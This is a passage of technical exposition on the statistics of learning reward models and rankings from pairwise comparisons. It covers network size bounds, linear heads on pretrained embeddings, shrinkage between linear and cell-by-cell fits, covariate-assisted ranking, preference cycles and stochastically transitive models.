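Luo and colleagues tested the trade-off between the two errors with artificial preferences. Each prompt was a set of ten numbers between 0 and 1, with two possible responses. One response had reward 2·sin(4z), where z was a randomly weighted sum of the sines of the ten numbers, and the other had the negative of that reward. Across typical prompts, this reward goes through about two full waves, so no weighted sum of the ten numbers could fit it.

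The networks had widths from 4 to 4,096 units and depths from 3 to 13 layers, which gave them between 64 and about 20 million parameters. Each network was trained on 16,384 comparisons, and the experiment was repeated 50 times. Regret fell as the networks became wider and deeper, hardly changed over a broad range of sizes, then rose for the largest networks. The pattern was the same when the answers followed the Thurstone model and with two other reward functions.

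This matches the predicted trade-off and suggests that developers don't need to know the smoothness of the reward to choose a reasonable size. But the test functions were easier than a general function of ten variables, because each depended on a single weighted sum of those variables. A network that finds this sum has only a one-dimensional curve left to learn. The experiment also kept the amount of data fixed, so we can't tell from it whether the error falls at the rate in the theorem as the data grows.

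In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues made 10% to 80% of the training comparisons ambiguous by replacing the true choice probability with a random number between 40% and 60%. Regret rose with the share of ambiguous comparisons, and it varied more between repetitions. They present this as evidence that clear preferences matter. The experiment tests the margin condition less directly, because the training answers became less informative while the true rewards, and therefore the margins on the test prompts, stayed the same.

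### A bound on log-loss

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their 2024 paper, bound the error in predicted probabilities. Their measure is excess log-loss with a cap on the log-ratio of true to predicted probability. For a suitable network that comes close enough to the best possible fit, the risk is at most of order

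n^(−(1+α)β/((1+α)β+d)),

again leaving out logarithms. The α here is different from the one in the margin condition. It describes how rare lopsided comparisons are: the share in which one side wins with a probability below t must be at most a constant times t^α. When α = 1, the bound has the standard rate. With ten dimensions and β = 2, it then halves with 11 times the data. With no restriction on lopsided pairs, α is 0, and halving the bound takes 64 times the data.

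The dimension d is the number of features of one response, even though each comparison involves two. A general classifier that took both feature vectors would have 2d inputs, and the same theory would require 64 times the data, instead of 11 times, to halve the risk when α = 1. A reward model avoids this because it applies one function to each response and subtracts the results.

To convert the bound into one for score differences, Sun and colleagues must divide by P(1 − P), which is close to zero for lopsided pairs. They recommend comparing responses with fairly similar rewards. This advice also follows from the information matrix of a linear fit, but it matters more for a flexible network. All pairs share the same weights in a linear fit, so close comparisons elsewhere help estimate the score difference for a lopsided pair. With a network, they help only as much as the smoothness of the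 function allows.

Sun and colleagues also tested a simpler training target. They trained a classifier to predict, from one response alone, whether that response had won its comparison, and used its log-odds as the score. They simulated the human judges with an existing reward model and added errors so that 5% to 38% of the answers were wrong. They evaluated each fitted model by the quality of the response it picked from 500 candidates. The Bradley-Terry network did better when fewer than 10% of the answers were wrong, and the classifier generally did better at higher error rates. The classifier also did better with 5,000 to 40,000 answers at a fixed, fairly high error rate. Their explanation is that a response's overall chance of winning varies less than its chance against each particular opponent, so it is easier to learn from noisy answers. The classifier's scores partly depend on which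 opponents a response faced, but this distortion apparently mattered less than the noise for picking a good response.

### What a pretrained embedding changes

The theory so far takes the features as given and assumes only that the score is a smooth function of them, which makes the success of reward models hard to explain. The language model Gemma 2B represents a prompt and response as an embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers. With d = 2,048 and β = 2, halving the risk at the standard rate takes 2^513 times as much data. Yet reward models learn from a few thousand comparisons, so the rewards they learn must be much simpler functions of the embedding than smoothness alone guarantees.

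One likely reason is that the language model's embedding already captures much of the nonlinearity in the reward. For example, if pretraining has produced a direction in the embedding for "suitable length for this task", a single weight on that direction captures the interaction between conciseness and task type. A linear head, which is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, can then have little approximation bias even when the reward is far from linear in features a person would name.

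A linear head on an embedding still has considerable variance. With 2,048 weights and 10,000 nearly even answers, 4p/n is 0.82, which gives a typical error of 0.9 points. With 500 answers, some weight vector will almost certainly fit every answer, so the unpenalised estimate is infinite. Developers have to penalise the weights or stop training early. A small nonlinear network on the same embedding also needs such limits, which may keep its effective number of parameters far below its nominal number. The choice between linear and nonlinear heads is therefore less clear than the choice between 10 weights and 1,024 cells.

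*Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared small models on fixed embeddings with fine-tuned language models. The small models were LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and a three-layer network with under 0.6 million parameters. Both used embeddings from Gemma 2B. The fine-tuned models were GPT-2 and Gemma 2B, trained on the text of the responses. The prompts came from a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and existing reward models supplied the answers to the comparisons. The number of pairs ranged from 500 to 10,000, and the share of wrong answers ranged from about 5% to about 45%.

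| Condition | Small models on embeddings, compared with fine-tuned models |
|---|---|
| Against GPT-2, all conditions | Better |
| Many wrong answers | As good or better |
| Few pairs | As good or better |
| Harmlessness, against Gemma 2B | About equal |
| Helpfulness, against Gemma 2B | Worse, as fine-tuning gained more from more and better answers |

The small models' results also varied less between training runs. Training on 10,000 pairs took LightGBM 8 seconds and the small network 28 seconds on CPUs, while fine-tuning Gemma 2B took 79 minutes on a GPU.

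The helpfulness results look like a crossover, with fine-tuning ahead once data are plentiful. Label noise acts much like a smaller sample. If noise multiplies all the log-odds by c < 1, it multiplies the simple fit's squared bias by c² but hardly changes the variance per answer, so the crossover sample size grows by a factor of 1/c². Raising the share of wrong answers from 30% to 45% lowers the typical log-odds from 0.85 to 0.20, which would make the crossover sample size about 18 times larger.

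The comparison with GPT-2 is less informative about the effect of the fitted model's size, because GPT-2 used its own, weaker representation while the small models used Gemma's. The small models were also nonlinear, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a linear head would have done.

More recent work has tried linear models on similar data. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that a linear reward model ordered 66% of test pairs correctly on the same public dataset, compared with 62% for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) fitted linear heads to the internal states of a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes its input through the same layers four times. On 8,000 held-out pairs, the heads picked the preferred reply about 61% of the time. Using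 the states from all four passes instead of only the last gave the head four times as many features but did not help. A linear head can therefore recover part of the preference signal, but we can't tell from these results how much a nonlinear head would add.

*BaseReward* (2025) tested that directly, in a reward model for images and text. A one-layer linear head performed worst of the designs tried. The best head had two layers with SiLU, a smooth nonlinear function, and further layers brought no significant gain. A moderate amount of nonlinearity apparently reduced bias by more than it added variance there. This fits the theory if the embedding removes most but not all of the linear head's bias, so that a small correction is enough and a deeper network has little more to learn.

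A linear head can still be enough for some tasks. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) obtained strong reward models for images and text by fitting only a linear head to a frozen model, using comparisons between captions and altered versions of them. What the head learned depended on the layer that supplied its features and the comparisons used to train it. Heads with similar benchmark scores could be good at different things, and a head that ordered more pairs correctly was not always better at picking the best of several captions. Retraining the linear head on comparisons built from checked outputs of the captioning model made it better at choosing captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy.

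## Estimators between the linear fit and one score per cell

A linear fit can leave a lasting error, while a separate score for every cell adds variance even where the linear fit is right. An analyst can instead keep the linear part and add a correction r:

s(x) = βᵀx + r(x).

Fixing r at zero gives the linear fit, and letting it vary freely in every cell gives the cell-by-cell fit. Several estimators lie between these two and differ in how they constrain r.

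### Four kinds of correction

The correction can consist of a few products of features. In the example with three two-valued attributes and one interaction, including the right product adds one weight and removes the bias. At 112 comparisons the risk is then 0.14, compared with 0.25 for both the linear and cell-by-cell fits. Adding a wrong product leaves the bias and raises the risk to 0.29. When there are many candidate products, an ℓ₁ penalty on their weights, but not on the main weights, can be used to select among them.

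For a continuous feature such as price, the correction can replace the straight line with a piecewise linear curve. Li and Xu divide the range at fixed breakpoints and create one feature per segment, which is 0 below the segment, rises linearly from 0 to 1 across it and stays at 1 above it. Each weight is the rise in score over its segment, so the model is still linear in its weights and the variance formula for linear fits applies. Ten features with five segments each need 50 weights, while dividing each feature into five bins would make almost ten million cells. But the model still adds the effects of different features together, so this correction can't represent an interaction.

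Cell offsets can represent any interaction. The analyst gives every cell its own offset and subtracts the sum of the squared offsets, divided by 2τ², from the log-likelihood. This amounts to assuming that the offsets come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, since, as Fang and colleagues note, the most probable scores under a prior are a penalised maximum-likelihood fit. Suppose a cell appears in c nearly even comparisons with opponents whose scores are already well known. Its unpenalised offset has variance 4/c, and the penalty multiplies it by

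τ² / (τ² + 4/c).

With τ = 0.25, the fit keeps 20% of the offset after 16 comparisons, 50% after 64 and 97% after 2,000. A cell with no comparisons keeps its linear score. A cell that wins every comparison gets a finite score if the linear fit is finite.

For continuous features, a Gaussian process with a linear mean likewise adds a correction to the linear prediction. An answer about one option also adjusts the correction for similar options. Far from any compared option, the correction returns to zero, leaving the linear prediction. Independent cell offsets are the special case in which only options in the same cell share a correction.

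### The ideal shrinkage factor

The simplest correction takes the gap between the cell-by-cell fit and the linear fit and keeps a fraction w of it. For each pair of options, the estimated score difference becomes

D(w) = D(linear) + w · (D(cell) − D(linear)).

When answers are nearly even, maximum likelihood behaves like least squares, and the noise in the gap is uncorrelated with the noise in the linear fit. The gap averages out to the part of the score difference that the linear fit misses, whose mean square is b². Its noise has variance V = 4(K − 1 − p)/n, the extra variance of the cell-by-cell fit. A fraction 1 − w of the bias therefore remains, along with a fraction w of the noise:

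risk = 4p/n + (1 − w)²b² + w²V.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = b² / (b² + V),

and substituting this back gives an excess over the linear fit's variance of

b²V / (b² + V).

This excess is smaller than both b² and V. At the crossover sample size, where b² equals V, the excess is half of either. If V is ten times b², the ideal weight is 9% and the excess is 0.91b², so mixing is hardly better than using the linear fit alone.

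In the three-attribute example, with an interaction of 0.25 and 112 comparisons, the linear fit's variance is 0.107, and b² and V are both 0.143. The ideal weight is therefore ½, and the excess of 0.071 brings the total risk to 0.18. The cell-by-cell fit would need 157 comparisons to match that risk.

### What it costs to estimate the bias

In practice, the analyst doesn't know b² but can compute T, the mean squared gap between the two fits. T includes noise as well as bias, so its expected value is b² + V.

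Meng (2010), in *Automated Bias-Variance Trade-off*, examines a formula from genetics that replaces b² with the squared gap, which gives w = T/(T + V). A larger gap moves the estimate towards the richer fit, but Meng questions whether the formula is better than the richer fit. With a single uncertain interaction, the formula's mean squared error is 47% of the free estimate's if the true interaction is zero, but 18% larger than the free estimate's if the true interaction is two standard errors from zero. With only one or two uncertain directions, no rule can improve on the free estimate for some true values without doing worse for others.

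With more than two directions, such a rule does exist. Hansen (2016), in *Efficient shrinkage in parametric models*, mixes an unrestricted maximum-likelihood fit with a restricted one and makes the weight on the restricted fit inversely proportional to the gap between them. In large samples, the mixture has lower risk than the unrestricted fit whatever the true parameters are. For q = K − 1 − p directions and nearly even answers, a rule of this type is

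w = 1 − (q − 2)V / (qT),

with w set to zero if the formula makes it negative. *Frequentist Shrinkage under Inequality Constraints* (2020) uses the same kind of cut-off: below a certain gap, the restricted estimate gets all the weight.

A more familiar approach is to test the restriction and then use one fit or the other. Akaike's information criterion (AIC), for example, picks the richer fit if its log-likelihood is higher by more than the number of extra parameters. *Restricted nonlinear shrinkage of high-dimensional residual covariance matrices in multivariate regressions* (2026) objects to such rules, in a different estimation problem, because a tiny change in the data can switch the estimate from one fit to the other. The table compares the options at 112 comparisons, using the normal approximation for nearly even answers:

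| Interaction | Linear | Cell-by-cell | Fit picked by AIC | Estimated weight | Ideal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

At an interaction of 0.25, having to estimate the weight loses about half of the possible gain. Using AIC to choose between the fits is worse than committing to either one in advance, because AIC tends to choose the cell-by-cell fit in the samples where noise has exaggerated the gap between them. Estimated shrinkage never does worse than the cell-by-cell fit in this table, but when the linear model is correct, its risk is 0.16, compared with 0.11 for the linear fit.

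The rule also gives a tentative weight for the cell-by-cell fit in the kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues. The weight would be 0.87 if all the answers were independent, and 0.5 if dependence between answers from the same person quadrupled the noise.

The linear model need not be true for this to work. Hansen treats the restriction as a belief about what the parameters are likely to be close to, and Fessler and Kasy, in *How to Use Economic Theory to Improve Estimators*, use restrictions from economic theory in the same way. Hansen also explains that shrinkage suits many small deviations from the restriction, while an ℓ₁ penalty suits a few large ones. The three-attribute example has a single interaction, which is why adding the right product term beats shrinking with even the ideal weight. Hansen's theory provides no confidence intervals for the shrunken scores.

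### Features plus a residual for each item

Rankings of universities, athletes or products often have both features and many comparisons per item. Fan, Hou and Yu (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*, give item i the score

s(i) = xᵢᵀβ + αᵢ,

where αᵢ is a residual that the features don't explain. Without a further condition the two parts are not identifiable. Raising the weight on a feature and lowering each residual by the same multiple of that feature leaves every score unchanged. Fan and colleagues therefore require the residuals to sum to zero and to be uncorrelated with every feature across the items:

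Σ αᵢ = 0 and Σ αᵢxᵢ = 0.

The weights β are then the coefficients from an ordinary least-squares regression of the item scores on the features. They depend on which items are on the list but not on how often respondents compare each pair, which does affect the limit of a misspecified linear fit.

This constraint does not shrink the fitted scores, which are the same as those from a fit with one score per item. With m items and d features, the model has m + d parameters and d + 1 constraints, so both fits have m − 1 free parameters. The model only splits each score into a linear part, xᵢᵀβ, and a residual. The split is useful when features change, because the analyst can update xᵢᵀβ and keep the residual. Reducing variance also requires shrinking the residuals.

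*Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores* (Fan, Hou and Yu, 2024) does this by assuming that at most k items have a nonzero residual. The scores then determine the weights and residuals if 2k + d + 1 is at most m. Any two solutions have nonzero residuals on at most 2k items in total, so at least d + 1 items have zero residual in both. The scores of those items determine the weights unless their features are degenerate.

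The estimator adds an ℓ₁ penalty on the residuals. With c comparisons per item, and ignoring constants, the total squared error of all the parameters is of order (k + d)(d + 1) log(m)/c. Without sparsity it would be of order m log(m)/c. For m = 1,000 items, d = 5 features and k = 20 exceptional items, (k + d)(d + 1) is 150, compared with 1,000 for m. With high probability the penalty sets every truly zero residual to zero, but it can also remove small real residuals. Refitting without the penalty, while keeping the removed residuals at zero, gives narrower intervals for the ranks, but those intervals ignore any real residuals that were removed.

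Fan and colleagues also derive a test of whether the features suffice. They correct the residuals for bias from the penalty, divide each by its standard error, and compare the largest with what chance would produce. This test is good at finding a few items that the linear fit gets badly wrong, but it can miss many small deviations that together add more to b².

*High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) restricts the features instead. It leaves every item's score free and allows more features than comparisons, but assumes that only d₀ of the features matter. The features can change from one comparison to the next, like the weight a horse carries in a race. The model is identifiable exactly when the comparisons connect all the items and no combination of up to 2d₀ features can be reproduced by item scores. A feature that never changes, such as a horse's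 birthplace, fails this condition because item scores can reproduce it. The results therefore don't apply to the kidney survey, whose profiles are fixed.

An ℓ₁ penalty on the feature weights then gives an error of at most the larger of two terms. For N comparisons among m items with d candidate features, and leaving out constants, these are

√(d₀ log(m + d)/N) and √d₀ · m · Δ/N.

The first is the usual error of a sparse fit. The second is the error added by estimating m item scores at the same time. Δ is larger when the comparisons connect the items poorly. In simulations with 300 items, 1,000 candidate features and about 28,000 comparisons, the error in the feature weights grew roughly in proportion to √d₀, as predicted, while the error in the item scores hardly changed until more than ten features mattered.

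Liu and colleagues tested the method on 1,114 horse races in Hong Kong, with 1,796 horses and 2,879 candidate features. They fitted the models to the first 885 races and predicted the other 229:

| Model | Winners predicted | Log-loss per race, fitted races | Log-loss per race, new races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse scores only | 16.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Horse scores and 103 selected features | 19.2% | 17.7 | 24.8 |
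| Horse scores and all features | 16.2% | 15.2 | 49.2 |

The model with all the features fitted the old races best but doubled the log-loss on new ones. The advantage of selected features over horse scores alone is less certain, because they predicted 44 winners correctly against 38.

The residual scores also changed the meaning of the weights. The weight on a horse's average past finishing position, where a higher number is worse, was −0.32 without horse scores and +0.65 with them. A bad record indicates a weak horse in the first model, but in the second the horse's score already accounts for its ability, so a bad record means it has finished lower than its ability suggests. Someone reading such weights as priorities could get the sign wrong.

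### Choosing by held-out answers

Depending on the method, the analyst has to choose the number of interactions, the breakpoints, τ or the strength of an ℓ₁ penalty. The analyst usually fits each candidate to part of the answers and computes its average log-loss on the rest. Differences in held-out log-loss estimate differences in excess log-loss. In five-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the answers into five parts, holds out each in turn and averages the results.

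Comparing fits on held-out answers is noisy. When the interaction is again 0.25 and 140 of 700 answers are held out, the cell-by-cell fit has less than a third of the linear fit's squared error, but its advantage in log-loss is only 0.014 per answer, with a standard error of 0.017. The linear fit would have the lower held-out log-loss about one time in five. Cross-validation uses all 700 answers for evaluation and cuts the standard error by more than half.

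The split should match how the scores will be used. If they are meant for a population and each respondent gives many answers, all of one person's answers should go on the same side of the split. Otherwise the held-out answers come from the same people as the fitted ones, and the test misses the error from having sampled those people rather than others. In the earlier example with personal deviations of half a point, this error makes up a third of the cell-by-cell fit's variance with eight cells and more than 80% with 81 cells. Splitting by answer would therefore favour the richer fit. But someone who wants to predict a known person's next answer, as Cousins and colleagues did, should hold out answers from that person. Liu and colleagues chose their penalty by time-series cross-validation, which keeps the races in order, because a forecaster can learn only from past races.

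Selection also adds error. In large samples, leaving out one answer at a time leads to nearly the same choices as AIC, so near the crossover, selecting this way can do worse than using either fit alone. The selected candidate's held-out loss is also biased downward. If 50 candidates were equally good and their held-out losses had independent errors of 0.017, the best would appear about 0.04 better than it is. Related candidates have correlated errors, which reduces this bias, but an unbiased estimate still needs answers that were not used in the selection.

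Log-loss gives little weight to lopsided pairs, so it can lead to the wrong choice of estimator when the aim is to estimate score differences. Weighting each held-out answer by 1/(P(1 − P)), where P is the preference probability from a preliminary fit, brings the criterion closer to squared error in those differences but makes it noisier.

### What oracle inequalities promise

Birgé (2006), in *Statistical estimation with model selection*, explains the theory with histograms. A histogram with D + 1 equal bins has a risk of at most the squared approximation error plus D/n. The best D depends on the unknown density, so Birgé calls the histogram that uses it an oracle. Formulas based on smoothness don't solve the problem, because the analyst doesn't know how smooth the density is, and one density satisfies many smoothness conditions that recommend different values of D. An oracle inequality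 states that a choice based on the data achieves

risk ≤ C × (risk bound of the oracle),

where C depends neither on the density nor on n.

For preference scores, the equivalent is that an analyst can choose the bin width from the data and still get the best rate for the true smoothness. When someone picks among M candidates with v held-out answers and the log-loss is bounded, the inequality typically has an extra term:

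excess log-loss ≤ C × (that of the best candidate) + C′ log(M)/v.

The number of candidates enters only through its logarithm, so trying 500 penalties instead of 50 raises the last term by about 60%. But the term can exceed the error it is meant to control. With 50 candidates and 1,000 held-out answers, log(M)/v is 0.004, while a cell-by-cell fit with eight cells and 4,000 answers has an excess log-loss of about 0.001. In that case the inequality doesn't help choose between two good fits, although it still protects against a very bad one.

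The guarantee also covers only the candidates the analyst tried and the pairs respondents compared. If every candidate omits the interaction that matters, even the oracle still has the resulting bias.

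## When no score function fits the comparisons

Adding features or giving every cell its own score removes a linear fit's bias only if some score function describes the preferences. It is possible that no score function fits the pooled answers, and then no set of features removes the error.

Suppose respondents prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability two thirds. The log-odds of each preference are log 2, or 0.69, and the three add up to 2.08. Under the Bradley-Terry model they must add up to zero, because the score differences around the cycle cancel.

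If respondents compare the three pairs equally often, the maximum-likelihood fit approaches equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. Collecting more answers does not remove the excess log-loss of 0.057 per answer.

Pooled comparisons can fail to fit any score function even when each person is consistent. If a third of the respondents rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This cycle is known as Condorcet's paradox and dates from the 1780s. Noise in the answers weakens the cycle. If each person's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for their first, second and third choices, each majority shrinks from two thirds to 52.7%.

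Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that if the comparisons connect all the options, scores exist exactly when the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of compared pairs. The sum can differ from zero even when all the majorities agree with one order. In Xing's example, A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, but people notice some differences more easily than others. The gap between B and C is obvious, while the larger gap between A and C is hard to see. With one choice of numbers, the results are:

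| Pair | Share of respondents | Share predicted by the best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

The fit ranks B first, even though the majority in every pair favours the better option. When respondents compare all pairs equally often, the fit reproduces each option's total wins, and B wins 64% of its comparisons while A wins 60%.

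Xing also studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers, and found more cyclic structure than sampling noise would produce.

### Splitting the loss in two

A reward model must give the same score to all responses with the same representation, so these responses form a group much like a feature cell. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how the loss changes when a finer representation splits these groups.

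For a pair of responses, let P be the pooled probability that people prefer one to the other, and Q the probability that the reward model predicts. Let P̃ be the average of P over all pairs that the representation can't tell apart from this one. Write D(P, Q) for the excess log-loss on one pair when the truth is P and the prediction is Q. Then

average D(P, Q) = average D(P, P̃) + average D(P̃, Q).

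The split is exact. The log-ratio of P to Q is the log-ratio of P to P̃ plus the log-ratio of P̃ to Q. The second term is the same for all pairs with the same representation, so averaging over those pairs replaces P with P̃.

Dong and colleagues call D(P, P̃) the embedding loss. It comes from giving different responses the same representation. They call D(P̃, Q) the agreement cost. Its minimum is the part that remains because no single set of scores matches the grouped preferences. In the three-option cycle, with the best scores for each representation, the two parts are:

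| Representation | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all three options | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Separates B from A and C | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Separates all three | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

If the representation puts A and C in the same group, A's win over B and C's loss to B average to a 50% win rate against B. Equal scores fit that rate perfectly, so the cycle appears only when the representation separates all three options.

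For the general case, Dong and colleagues derive lower bounds on the embedding loss and the agreement cost. The embedding loss is at least 2e, where e is the average of (P − P̃)², and e can't rise if each new representation only splits existing groups. The bound on the agreement cost is proportional to how often three random responses form a cycle in the grouped preferences, with every majority at least δ above one half. A cycle whose original majorities exceed one half by at least 2δ remains after grouping unless the averaging changes one of its probabilities by more than δ, which is rare when e is small. As e falls with finer representations, the guaranteed number of cycles rises, and so does the bound on the agreement cost.

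Both parts are defined for the whole population, with unlimited data. The agreement cost is therefore separate from the variance of flexible estimators, and collecting more answers does not lower its minimum. A developer can introduce an agreement cost by switching to a richer representation.

### Whether the total can rise

If a finer representation only splits existing groups, the lowest achievable log-loss can't rise, because the developer can reproduce any earlier score function by giving all the pieces of an old group that group's score. So if the agreement cost grows, the embedding loss must fall by at least as much. In the three-option cycle, the two changes cancel exactly.

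The lower bounds don't contradict this. Adding the bound on the embedding loss to the guaranteed bound on the agreement cost gives a constant minus at least 22e. This sum is smallest for the coarsest representation, so it doesn't imply an intermediate optimum. A lower bound can also rise while the actual loss falls, and it can be well below the actual loss. When the representation separates all three options in the cycle, the bound on the agreement cost is a little under a third of the true value.

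The bounds also require that the predicted probability for a pair is never farther from 50% than P̃. The best-fitting scores in Xing's example violate this condition by predicting 73% for a pair on which only 60% agree, although Dong and colleagues describe the condition as mild. The exact split holds without it.

Dong and colleagues nevertheless report that the total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. As the dimension grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. They used simulated preferences and three real datasets: Jester (joke ratings), Sushi (rankings of sushi types) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot dialogues). A pretrained text encoder supplied the representations for the real data, and each group of items got one score.

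Overfitting is an unlikely cause of the minimum on the real data, because the researchers computed the loss on the same full datasets they used for fitting. The gradient descent they used to fit the scores may have stopped too far from the optimum when there were many groups. The groups for the real data may also not have been perfectly nested. For DPO, the researchers took implicit scores from a fixed language model and averaged them within each group. They did not refit the scores, so a finer grouping need not lower the loss. The experiments show that the two parts move in opposite directions, but they are weak evidence that a well-fitted richer model does worse with unlimited data.

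The paper also considers repeated training, in which each round shifts the responses towards those with higher scores. The comparison distribution then changes as well as the representation, so the argument about nested groups no longer applies, and neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to fall. In a simulation of ten rounds, the total loss rose.

With limited data, cycles do make richer fits less attractive. Giving A, B and C separate scores adds about 1/n to the excess log-loss and removes none of the 0.057, so it never does better than giving them equal scores. The crossover depends on how much a richer fit reduces the long-run loss. If the long-run excess log-loss is 0.003 for the linear fit and 0.002 with one score per cell, reaching the crossover takes about three times as much data as it would if the cell scores removed the whole 0.003.

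### One probability for every pair

An analyst can avoid the error that comes from making every pair fit one set of scores by estimating a separate probability for each pair instead. For K options, this takes (K − 1)(K − 2)/2 more free parameters than one score per option, or 21 more for the eight profiles in the kidney survey. If cycles add 0.001 to the score model's log-loss, the pairwise model would start to predict better than the score model at about 21/(2 × 0.001) = 10,500 answers, somewhat more than the survey collected.

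Pairwise models are also slow to use. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that the work needed to rank K responses with them grows as K². Choosing among 500 candidates takes 500 evaluations with a score function, but 124,750 if the model has to judge every pair. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) reduces the number of parameters by assuming that the table of probabilities has approximately low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns explain most of it. But even a perfect table doesn't determine which option to pick when the majorities form a cycle.

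### Keeping the order without the formula

Preferences can also have a clear order and still not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example with four cars. Their fuel economies are 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and their comfort follows the same order. Buyers always choose the more economical car if the difference is at least 10, and otherwise decide mostly by comfort. The example gives these probabilities:

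| Pair | Probability |
|---|---|
| Car 1 over car 2 | 6/8 |
| Car 3 over car 4 | 5/8 |
| Car 1 over car 3 | 7/8 |
| Car 2 over car 4 | 1 |

If probabilities depended only on score differences, the top two rows would mean that the gap between cars 1 and 2 is larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4. The gap between cars 1 and 3 would then have to be larger than the gap between cars 2 and 4, but the bottom two rows show the opposite. Replacing the logistic curve with another increasing curve doesn't remove this contradiction.

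The cars do satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that the options can be ordered so that a higher option is at least as likely as a lower one to beat any third option. Shah and colleagues cite choice data from Ballinger and colleagues that were inconsistent with every parametric curve tested but usually consistent with strong stochastic transitivity.

With m options and one answer per pair, the best possible mean squared error of the estimated probabilities is of order 1/m, up to logarithms. This is the same as for the Bradley-Terry model, even though this class is much larger. Once the order is known, the probabilities in each row of the table can only rise or only fall, so each answer also helps estimate neighbouring probabilities. The error can't be much lower, because each option's probability of beating the next one in the order can be anything from one half to 1, and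 there is only one answer to estimate it from.

If respondents compare only some pairs, chosen at random, the rate becomes about m/n for n answers. Fitting a score for every option gives the same rate, so dropping the formula adds little error. If the analyst also drops strong transitivity and assumes only that the majorities agree with some order, the worst-case error in the probabilities is almost as large as with no assumption at all.

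The difficulty is computation. The estimator that reaches the best rate searches every possible order, and 20 options already have 2.4 quintillion. Faster methods have larger guaranteed errors. These are the orders of magnitude, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Method | Mean squared error | With 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| Search over all orders | m^(−1) | 0.001 |
| Best known efficient method | m^(−5/6) | 0.003 |
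| Two-dimensional sorting | m^(−3/4) | 0.006 |
| Singular value thresholding | m^(−1/2) | 0.032 |

Singular value thresholding keeps only the strongest patterns in the table of answers. Shah and colleagues proved that its worst-case rate is exactly m^(−1/2). *Breaking the 1/√n Barrier* (2018) introduced the sorting method. *Optimal level set estimation for non-parametric tournament and crowdsourcing problems* (2024) gives the rate of the best efficient method and shows that the gap disappears if the table contains only a few distinct probabilities. *Statistical and computational challenges in ranking* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2025) reports that researchers still conjecture a permanent gap for strong stochastic transitivity. A similar conjecture about ranking experts by their answers to questions turned out to be false.

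In simulations by Shah and colleagues, the Thurstone fit was more accurate than thresholding when the answers followed the Thurstone model. When the answers did not follow the model, because the better option won 90% of the time in every pair, the error of the Thurstone fit stopped shrinking as the number of options grew, while the error of thresholding continued to fall.

### Ranking with and without the formula

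The formula also does little to reduce the number of comparisons needed when the goal is only a ranking. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) ranks options by their Borda score, the probability of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Its algorithm compares each unplaced option with random opponents, records its share of wins, and stops testing it once that share is precise enough to place it. Finding the best k options takes about 1/gap² comparisons per option, up to logarithmic factors, where the gap is the distance between the option's Borda score and the nearest score on the other side of the cutoff.

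Heckel and colleagues prove that when answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, an algorithm that uses the model can reduce the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that no preference is close to unanimous. Even with the model, telling two nearly equal options apart takes many noisy answers. When preferences are nearly unanimous, the model can help a lot, because a sorting algorithm needs only about m log m comparisons to find the best option, while Heckel and colleagues' algorithm needs about m² log m.

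In simulations with ten options, two algorithms designed for parametric models needed fewer comparisons than a model-free algorithm only when some preferences were close to unanimous. Replacing some of the probabilities with random numbers made both parametric algorithms fail often, but the model-free algorithm still worked.

Linear fits can still be useful despite this result. The parametric models in the theorem give every option its own free score and use no features, so the theorem doesn't cover how much less data a linear fit needs.

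Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, keeps one score per option but learns the curve that turns score differences into probabilities. The method starts with the logistic curve and fits the scores. It then replaces the curve with the best-fitting one that never decreases, and can repeat both steps. The error on the training data never rises, but too many repetitions overfit, so Yamasaki chooses their number by cross-validation. The learned curve can reach exactly 0, where log-loss can be infinite, so the main experiments use squared error in the probabilities.

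When simulated answers came from a curve other than the Bradley-Terry model's, the method usually predicted new pairs better than that model. The advantage appeared with many players or matches, where assuming the wrong curve matters, and with very little data, where the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit produced extreme scores. On football and baseball results, the method improved predictions only when a small share of the data went into the fit. On tennis results, with 457 players, it helped over a wider range of shares. Its rankings were also better in most cases, partly because it declares a tie when there is little evidence.

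These models differ in which of the examples they can represent:

| Model | Better option always wins 90% | Four cars | Three-option cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | No | No | No |
| Isotonic Bradley-Terry | Yes | No | No |
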